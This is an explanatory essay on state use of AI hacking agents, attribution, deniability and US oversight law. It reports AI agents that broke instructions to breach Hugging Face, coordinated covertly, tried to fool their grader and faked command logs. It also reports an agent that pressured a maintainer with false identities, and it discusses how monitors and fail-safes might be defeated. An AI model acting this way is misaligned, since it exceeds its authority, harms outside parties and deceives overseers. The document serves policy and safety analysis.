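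Attribution often fails, and researchers can't judge how well a sponsor supervised an operation without knowing who the sponsor was. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations With AI, New Report Shows*, 29 percent had links to Russia, 6 percent had links to China, and 65 percent remained unattributed.

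Motives are even harder to establish. Recorded Future (2026) reports that Russian hackers shifted to techniques "optimized for stealth, deniability, and durability", but analysts usually have to infer such aims from the techniques, and the same quiet methods serve both stealth and deniability, as with the silent agents in IAPS's forecast. None of the public accounts of these cases includes an order to watch an operation less closely so that the state could deny it.

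Captured records could help distinguish these motives because they may include the instructions people gave and the questions the agents asked. Dream recovered what it called the "complete operational workspace" of the agents that attacked Taiwan, but declined to share the data with Reuters.

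## Would "the AI acted on its own" work as a denial?

Once investigators have traced an AI agent to a state, the state can no longer plausibly deny involvement in the operation, but it could still claim that the agent did something nobody had told it to do. This would have been a weak excuse for older attack software, which mostly followed fixed steps, even if it sometimes spread further than its developers intended. It became much more believable in 2026, when several organisations admitted that AI agents under test had acted against outsiders without being told to.

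Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the results don't measure how often ordinary products fail. But a covert hacking agent would probably also have internet access and few safeguards.

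### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The most serious known case also happened in July 2026. Agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through one specified flaw. The agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network.

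Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for other routes. On 8 July, one of them started leaving messages in Artifactory by creating folders whose names contained the text. About 1,200 agents found this message board and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

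Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. However, they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for the solutions.

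On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that let them run commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator access to several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

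Nobody had ordered the attack. METR found that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to the specified flaw. Agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway to help the group. They also received requests from one another, which they may have treated as instructions. During its active periods, one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

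OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company took it offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the new board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

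### What settled the facts

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

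These matching records showed whose agents had broken in, but Hugging Face's records couldn't show what OpenAI had told the agents to do. Investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts for that. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The check is useful because many messages would have had no matching action if OpenAI had held back many transcripts. But it isn't fully independent, since OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board.

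The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR indicated where it thought a removal mattered. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model. The three of them had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

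In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

Hugging Face accepted that the attack was an accident without waiting for this investigation. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had no obvious reason to attack Hugging Face, and its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. A rival government would be much less trusting of an intelligence service that it already suspects of spying.

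Another OpenAI incident shows how silence can make an accident look worse. On 18 June, an agent researching public healthcare spending ran into blocks and got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and three other government systems. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics rather than individual claims, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. But the Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it. If a foreign intelligence service had run the agent and stayed silent for that long, Australia would have had good reason to suspect espionage.

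### The objection to the word "rogue"

Some security specialists object to the idea that these agents went rogue. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame*, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that an agent is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, by a route they failed to anticipate. He says that calling it rogue gives companies a scapegoat and distracts them from building firm limits on what agents can access. Montel's company sells security products, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI's report partly supports him. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. Some of its training tasks had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unauthorised ways, and that behaviour increased as training went on.

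Still, the agents did break an explicit instruction, which matters to a government deciding whether another state has attacked it. Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's choices made it more likely and its staff missed chances to prevent it. The claim that an AI acted on its own can therefore be true, in that nobody ordered the attack, and still leave out most of why it happened. It is also a poor legal defence, because a state is responsible for an agent that its own service runs.

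### Why a true excuse might not be believed

A rival learns very little from a state's claim that an intrusion was an accident, because a guilty state would make the same claim. Evidence helps only if an honest state is more likely than a guilty one to produce it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much records can matter. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the intrusion was an accident, or odds of 1 to 4. A state that had a real accident can show convincing records 80 percent of the time, while a guilty state can forge them 10 percent of the time. An honest state is therefore eight times as likely as a guilty one to produce convincing records. Seeing them raises the rival's odds of an accident to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. If the state shows nothing, the rival's estimate falls to about 5 percent.

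A state that had a real accident but kept few records can't show that it was an accident, so the rival treats it like a state with something to hide. The rival also knows that agent software normally produces logs, and will wonder why there are so few.

Intelligence services have innocent reasons to keep transcripts secret, since transcripts could reveal their methods and other targets. If honest states showed their records only 20 percent of the time, silence would lower the rival's belief in the denial only from 20 to about 18 percent. But the rival would still be about as suspicious of an honest state as before.

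### A real accident, truthfully reported

Suppose again that an agent sent to copy files from a rival's defence ministry shuts down a hospital, and that the sponsor admits it. A warning that arrives while doctors can still limit the damage is fairly convincing evidence that the sponsor didn't intend it, because a sponsor that wanted the damage would lose by giving the warning. A warning three months later proves little. It also helps if the sponsor explains how to stop the agent and shows the limits it had set before launch.

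If the state truthfully says that its agent acted on its own, it gives up deniability abroad for the whole operation, because explaining what happened at the hospital means admitting that it was breaking into the ministry. It also tells its allies and enemies that it lost control of a weapon, and its leaders may face an inquiry at home. Admitting that an agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, is less embarrassing because there was no hostile mission to confess.

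A rival government may not believe that an AI acted on its own. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks that if agents accessed sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it would be unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

### A deliberate attack passed off as an accident

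A state could also shut down the hospital on purpose and blame the agent. The rival's best clue is whether the damage helped the state. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face, but a state would look very suspicious if its agent disabled a rival's air defences just before a war. The state could offer forged transcripts, but they would have to match the victim's records, which the forger may never have seen.

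The excuse might be useful even if nobody believes it. A rival that wants to avoid a war can accept the story in public, as governments have done with other implausible denials. Surveys suggest that people are less willing to retaliate against a sponsor when a proxy carried out the attack, but those surveys were about human proxies.

The lie harms the state in every way the true confession would, and in some other ways. The state admits that the agent was its own, and a second "accident" will be harder to believe than the first. The rival can demand that the state stop using such agents, or use the same excuse for an attack in return. The state also weakens its own threats, because if it claims that it can't control its agents, it can't credibly promise that the attacks will stop once the rival gives in.

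### An agent left loose on purpose

Finally, a state might give an agent a broad goal and few limits, so that the state can benefit from anything useful the agent does and, if an act causes an outcry, truthfully say that nobody ordered it. An official does much the same with a human subordinate by telling them to "weaken" a ministry and asking no questions.

Complete logs would show a vague order followed by the agent's own decision, so they would not settle this case. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that every unstated assumption in an instruction leaves room for interpretation, and that outsiders find it hard to tell interpretation from autonomy. The rival would learn more by asking what the state had forbidden the agent to do. OpenAI could point to a clear restriction in the agents' instructions, but a state that had not restricted its agent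 could not.

The state would also struggle to claim surprise, because the incidents of 2026 made it widely known that agents with hard goals may exceed their task. A rival could reasonably treat the result as reckless and respond almost as it would to an intended attack. The state gives up real control in exchange for this flexibility, since the agent may do something that helps nobody. The arrangement may still appeal to an individual official, because no order for the hospital attack has his name on it.

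No state is publicly known to have blamed an AI agent for an operation against a rival, although one could have done so in private. One likely reason is that the excuse requires a state to admit that the agent was its own, which it has no reason to do as long as it can deny any involvement.

### The October 2026 guidance on control incidents

Three American agencies have taken a step towards making it possible to check such claims. On 16 October 2026, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (civilian network defence) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Under the paper's definition of a control incident, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a third country had hijacked the agent with hidden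 instructions, the agent's actions would count as instructed.

This definition makes it harder for a state to benefit from giving an agent few limits, because it measures the agent's conduct against the limits its operator imposed. These limits can be implicit, so a state could argue that attacking a hospital was obviously off limits. But a state that had written down no limits would have little evidence that the agent broke any.

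The ten practices would also produce much of the evidence that an honest state needs. The agencies recommend that operators write down the scope of each task, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and work with outside auditors. After an incident, operators should preserve the model and its computing environment as far as an investigation requires, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. This matters because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this makes incidents hard to reproduce. Investigators could run an agent many times to see how often it repeats an act, but a state is unlikely to give a rival access to its hacking model.

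The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test advanced agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They don't require an intelligence service to show anything to a foreign government. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed even in the commercial cases the agencies wrote them for.

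Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes stricter rules for a new American programme in which private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government control. If the companies use AI, their systems would have to keep tamper-proof logs, and the government would have to tell Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. These rules would be more useful for checking a state's claims than rules that apply only to tests, because they would also cover real operations.

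Outsiders can't replace these records with their own observations. *Signals in the Noise* concludes that public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the most useful evidence is private, so a state that hosts its own model would have to supply most of the evidence of its own innocence.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day in similar wording, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. The two countries also agreed to hold a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

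The channel could help most with a real accident, because a government could use it to warn the other side before that side had worked out who was attacking. But the public statements left out important details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing it. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, and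 VOA did not report that the channel had opened.

Each government can also warn the other only about incidents it knows about. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need. When they wrote in October, no American federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and China divided AI supervision among several agencies. If an intelligence service caused the incident, its government would presumably have the information, but would have to confess to the operation to use the channel.

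## Can an operation be secret abroad and closely supervised at home?

A government has to know what its agents have done before it can admit it or confidently deny it, so it has a reason to watch an operation and keep records even if no rival will ever see them. The most serious objection to the argument so far is that a state can hide an operation from a rival without hiding it from itself. Intelligence services keep the names of their informants in files that foreigners rarely see. If David Sanger's sources were right, President Obama reviewed the progress of Stuxnet in the White House while the United States admitted nothing.

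The objection works well for deniability abroad but less well for deniability at the top, because legislators, prosecutors and the next government may be able to read the operation's records. Close supervision at home therefore depends partly on whether anyone can make leaders keep records that might later embarrass them. The United States has tried to require such records by law since 1974.

### Fifty years of American law

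The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 introduced the presidential finding. It also required the president to describe each covert operation to the appropriate committees of Congress in a "timely fashion", which the law did not define. A president who had made a finding could hardly tell Congress later that he had known nothing about the operation, although the amendment didn't require him to put the finding in writing.

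The next change followed a failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter had not told the intelligence committees about the mission beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group in future, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress then allowed presidents to limit advance notice of the most sensitive operations to eight members, now known as the Gang of Eight. They are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

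The Iran-Contra affair showed how easily a president could get around these rules. In 1986 the director of central intelligence signed an agreement to give a congressional committee prior notice of certain arms shipments, reportedly several months after President Reagan had secretly authorised missiles for Iran (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Once the affair was public, Reagan issued a directive requiring written findings and prohibiting retroactive ones. Congress made both rules law in 1991. The same act repealed Hughes-Ryan and gave covert action its first statutory definition (Conner, *Intelligence Oversight*).

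Under the law now in force, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a covert operation goes through these steps:

1. The president determines in a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can decide first, but someone has to record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
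2. The finding names every agency that will take a significant part. It also states whether the government expects to use a third party outside its own control, such as a foreign militia. It can't approve something that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute.
3. The president reports the finding to the intelligence committees in writing, normally before the operation starts.
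4. While the operation runs, the agencies keep the committees informed, including about "significant failures", and give them any information they request for their work. The president reports significant changes in writing.
5. The president also has to prepare a written plan for what to do if someone exposes that type of activity.

The law requires all this paperwork because the government intends to hide its role. DeVine points out that the same rules apply when an agency uses cyber capabilities for a covert action. In the United States, then, the government can be legally required to keep more records because it wants to deny involvement, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about deniability.

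The rules for military hackers show the difference. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". This means an operation by the armed forces that is meant to affect a terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also either carry at least a medium risk of consequences such as damage to bystanders, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or "result in medium or high collateral effects". If a military AI agent shut down a hospital, the operation would therefore probably qualify even if the planners had expected no such damage.

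| | Covert action | Sensitive military cyber operation | Other military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the president need to make a finding? | Yes | No | No |
| When does Congress find out? | Normally before the start | Within 48 hours afterwards | At the next quarterly briefing |
| Which committees? | Intelligence | Defence | Defence |
| Is there a written plan in case of exposure? | Yes | Not under these rules | Not under these rules |

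The defence secretary must also send the congressional defence committees a quarterly summary of the military's legal reviews of cyber weapons, and report the use of an approved weapon within 48 hours. A few members of Congress may therefore have seen summaries of reviews of AI-driven cyber tools, though no state is known to have published such a review.

### What the law leaves out

The president can limit knowledge of an operation to very few people. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service complain that members of the Gang of Eight can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they hear with colleagues. A legislator who can't ask an expert is unlikely to spot a weakness in the plans for controlling an AI agent. In 1991, members of Congress said they expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge of these operations just as tightly internally. That would leave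 fewer officials who could catch a mistake.

Since 2010, the president has had to explain in writing why he is limiting notice. After 180 days he must either open the finding to the full committees or explain again why he won't. He can also withhold advance notice if he informs the full committees afterwards and gives his reasons. Congress cannot veto an operation, though it can express its opposition or refuse to refill the CIA's reserve fund. Most of the evidence is secret, so it is unclear how well presidents have complied with these rules.

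Many secret operations do not count as covert action, because the definition excludes intelligence gathering. An AI agent that only copied files from a rival's defence ministry would need no finding, though other rules on reporting intelligence activities would apply. If the agent were also meant to wipe the files, the operation would look much more like covert action.

The exclusion for traditional military activities matters even more for hacking. In 2018 Congress declared that a clandestine military cyber operation counts as a traditional military activity. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* defines such an operation as one meant not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", almost the same phrase that defines covert action. The operation must also serve a listed purpose, such as carrying out an approved military plan or defending against hostile hackers.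 As a result, the CIA might need a presidential finding to disrupt a ministry's computers, while military hackers could do the same with the defence secretary's approval and tell different committees afterwards. An administration that found the covert-action rules too burdensome could give the job to the military.

Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the 48-hour rule would not change the oversight of operations that prepare for a later attack, such as gaining access to a network before a war. Congress has since rewritten the definition of the operations the rule covers, but it still includes only those intended to have an effect. An agent that sat quietly in a power company's network for a year might therefore appear only in the quarterly briefings, even though an agent left alone for that long especially needs supervision.

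None of these rules requires a court to approve a finding, and the press sees one only if it leaks. The public therefore relies on a few legislators who are not free to talk about what they know.

The covert-action statute also deals mostly with the decision to run an operation and doesn't tell an agency how closely to watch its proxy or its software. The committees can demand information that an agency has "in its possession", which excludes logs that nobody kept. An agency can report a significant failure only if it finds out about it. The statute makes it hard for a president to deny having approved an operation, but an agency could comply with the law and still know little about what happened afterwards.

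Other states have weaker rules or none. Malik and colleagues found that even in democracies, the law often keeps overseers away from ongoing operations. The intelligence services of Russia and China answer to no independent legislature. Their leaders may still supervise operations closely, since they have their own reasons to distrust their spies, but nobody can make them do so or keep a record.

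### Why AI should make close supervision easier

Even without a law, a state can supervise an AI agent more easily than it can most human proxies. It can own the computers, hold a copy of the model and keep logs at little expense. The agent also has no constituency of its own, so an intelligence service doesn't have to offer it money, territory or a share of power in return for a report, as it might have to with a militia.

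These advantages make the objection very strong for an agent on the state's own computers. A service that doesn't watch such an agent probably has a reason other than fear of exposure abroad, such as haste, the effort of reading the logs or a leader's wish not to know.

But owning an agent doesn't guarantee control over it. OpenAI had logs and early warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and didn't act on them in time. A secret service could make the same mistake, and fewer outsiders could notice.

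### American policy on AI agents

In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted by Just Security, the United States publicly promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make AI models and related technology available on its classified systems. Just Security also cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency (NSA) deploy Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

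Much less is public about who must approve such operations or review what the agents do. Dotterrer and colleagues, of the US Army's cyber institute, write that existing frameworks assume either a human decision-maker or a narrow tool under direct human supervision. They found that no organisation had specifically addressed the new problems that autonomous AI raises for the law of cyber operations. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons expressly excluded cyber capabilities. Classified rules may well exist, but outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

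The covert-action law applies to AI agents as it does to any other tool, but it does not expressly require a finding to mention that software will be choosing the steps of an operation. A finding has to state whether the government plans to use a third party, such as an outside militia, because Congress wanted to know about partners that American officials might not control. An AI agent run by the CIA is not a third party, so this requirement does not cover it. The committees could still ask about AI agents if they thought to do so.

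The most detailed public rules for outside hackers are in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum from August. It sets up a programme in which private American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop and immediately notify the government. The government can also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

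These rules cover instructions, reporting and the power to stop, and they show that a government can supervise secret work by contractors on paper if it wants to. But the memorandum sends the programme's annual reports to two White House officials and doesn't mention reports to Congress. It also describes the work as part of federal law enforcement, and traditional law enforcement is another exclusion from the definition of covert action. (Whether paying a company to break into foreign computers is "traditional" is debatable.)

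The memorandum doesn't mention AI agents, and Just Security notes that it doesn't rule them out. It even encourages officials to automate parts of the programme. Requiring written approval for every operation would be hard to combine with using an agent that picks its own next target. Officials would have to reject such agents, restrict them to a list of approved targets, or approve operations so broad that the approval would give them little control over what the agent did.

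### The dispute over limits on classified use

A developer could in theory provide the outside check that secrecy removes, by refusing certain uses or watching for abuse. The United States spent much of 2026 arguing over whether developers may do this. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since November 2024, according to a March court decision, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a version with different safeguards for national security users.

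The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 3 March, after talks had broken down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products. Anthropic sued in two courts.

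The government's main argument was that "operational control" belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in remarks quoted by MeriTalk. It also argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the government. He accepts that a company may decline government business, but argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on.

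Anthropic said its usage policy ruled out some uses that the model had not been developed for or was not ready for. It argued that the government was punishing it for saying so publicly and had skipped the required procedures. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in court. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get it blacklisted.

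In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the majority read as not requiring hostile intent by the supplier.

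A permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second is still in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, but other agencies can use it. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so the ruling doesn't by itself prevent the CIA from using Claude in a covert operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

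Both sides have a reasonable point. A commander can't base a plan on a tool that might refuse halfway through, and a government that insists on being allowed every lawful use loses the objections of the people who know the model best. But the dispute was mainly about limits that a developer sets in advance, through its contract and its training, rather than about monitoring. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. Neither of the two disputed limits was a general ban on hacking, so both sides might have accepted an operation against a foreign ministry.

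The appeals court's reasoning could still affect covert operations. Training a model to refuse some requests is a kind of supervision that works without any contact, even inside a rival's network. If the government treats refusals as a security risk, suppliers will have a strong incentive to remove them, and any remaining restraint will have to come from the intelligence service that uses the model.

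### Ways to combine secrecy and supervision

Researchers at IAPS, writing in Just Security, propose that the most dangerous operations by highly autonomous hacking agents should require approval from senior executive officials and a written risk assessment. They compare this to the existing rules on covert action. The proposal would improve on those rules because it could cover military operations that need no presidential finding, and because officials would have to write down what might go wrong. A finding mainly has to explain why the operation is worthwhile. Congress could use these assessments in its oversight, since DeVine lists risk assessment, including unintended consequences and loss of life, among five areas for overseers to examine.

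Officials can write the assessment at home before launch, so the main obstacle is a leader who wants to be able to deny his part in the decision. He will resist the proposal, and only a law or a stubborn legislature is likely to overcome his resistance.

A related proposal in Just Security, for the programme of private hacking companies, would have senior officials certify that an AI system is technically fit and politicians certify that its use is appropriate. Congress would hear about refusals as well as approvals. This would make it harder for politicians to claim later that they had left everything to the technicians.

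Sealed logs would help with supervision after launch. The software around the agent could compute a short digital fingerprint of each log entry and build it into the next one, so that anyone who later changed or deleted an entry would break the chain. Each day the service could give an inspector only the latest fingerprint, which would reveal nothing about the operation but would let him check after an accident that the log he received was the original. He would also need a legal right to see the log, and the agent must not be able to write to it directly. Even then, sealing the log would not reveal anything that the software never recorded.

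Sealed logs remove most of the conflict between secrecy and supervision when an agent runs on the state's own computers, but not when it runs inside a rival's network, because getting the log home still requires contact.

Developers could also assign staff with security clearances to classified projects. They would know the model's weaknesses better than most officers and could help test it, read its logs and investigate accidents. Given the dispute over Claude, it would be difficult to settle whether they could stop an operation. A government that wants full operational control is unlikely to agree to that. It might accept advisers who can warn the commander and report to an inspector but have no power to stop the operation themselves. Their independence would be limited, since their employer wants to keep the contract. They would also know no more than the service does about an agent that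 has stopped communicating.

Of these measures, only fail-safes that need no contact still work once a silent agent is inside a rival's network. They include an end date, a fixed list of permitted systems, and a second AI system that watches the first. If a rival triggers one, the sponsor's mission fails, but the hospital keeps running. Just Security warns, however, that a capable agent might defeat these fail-safes.

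The sponsor also can't tell from a fail-safe alone whether it worked. The defence secretary has to notify Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, but if the agent sends no reports, he may not know that the operation has finished or what it damaged, and his notice could describe little more than the plan.

A state can reduce this problem by launching fewer such agents. Just Security recommends that AI operations in the programme for private companies target only groups where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, and IAPS wants states to promise never to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems. The written risk assessment could apply the same principle to every silent agent by stating how long it may run without contact, the worst damage it could do in that time, and which official accepts that risk. If no official is willing to sign the assessment, the service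 shouldn't launch the agent.
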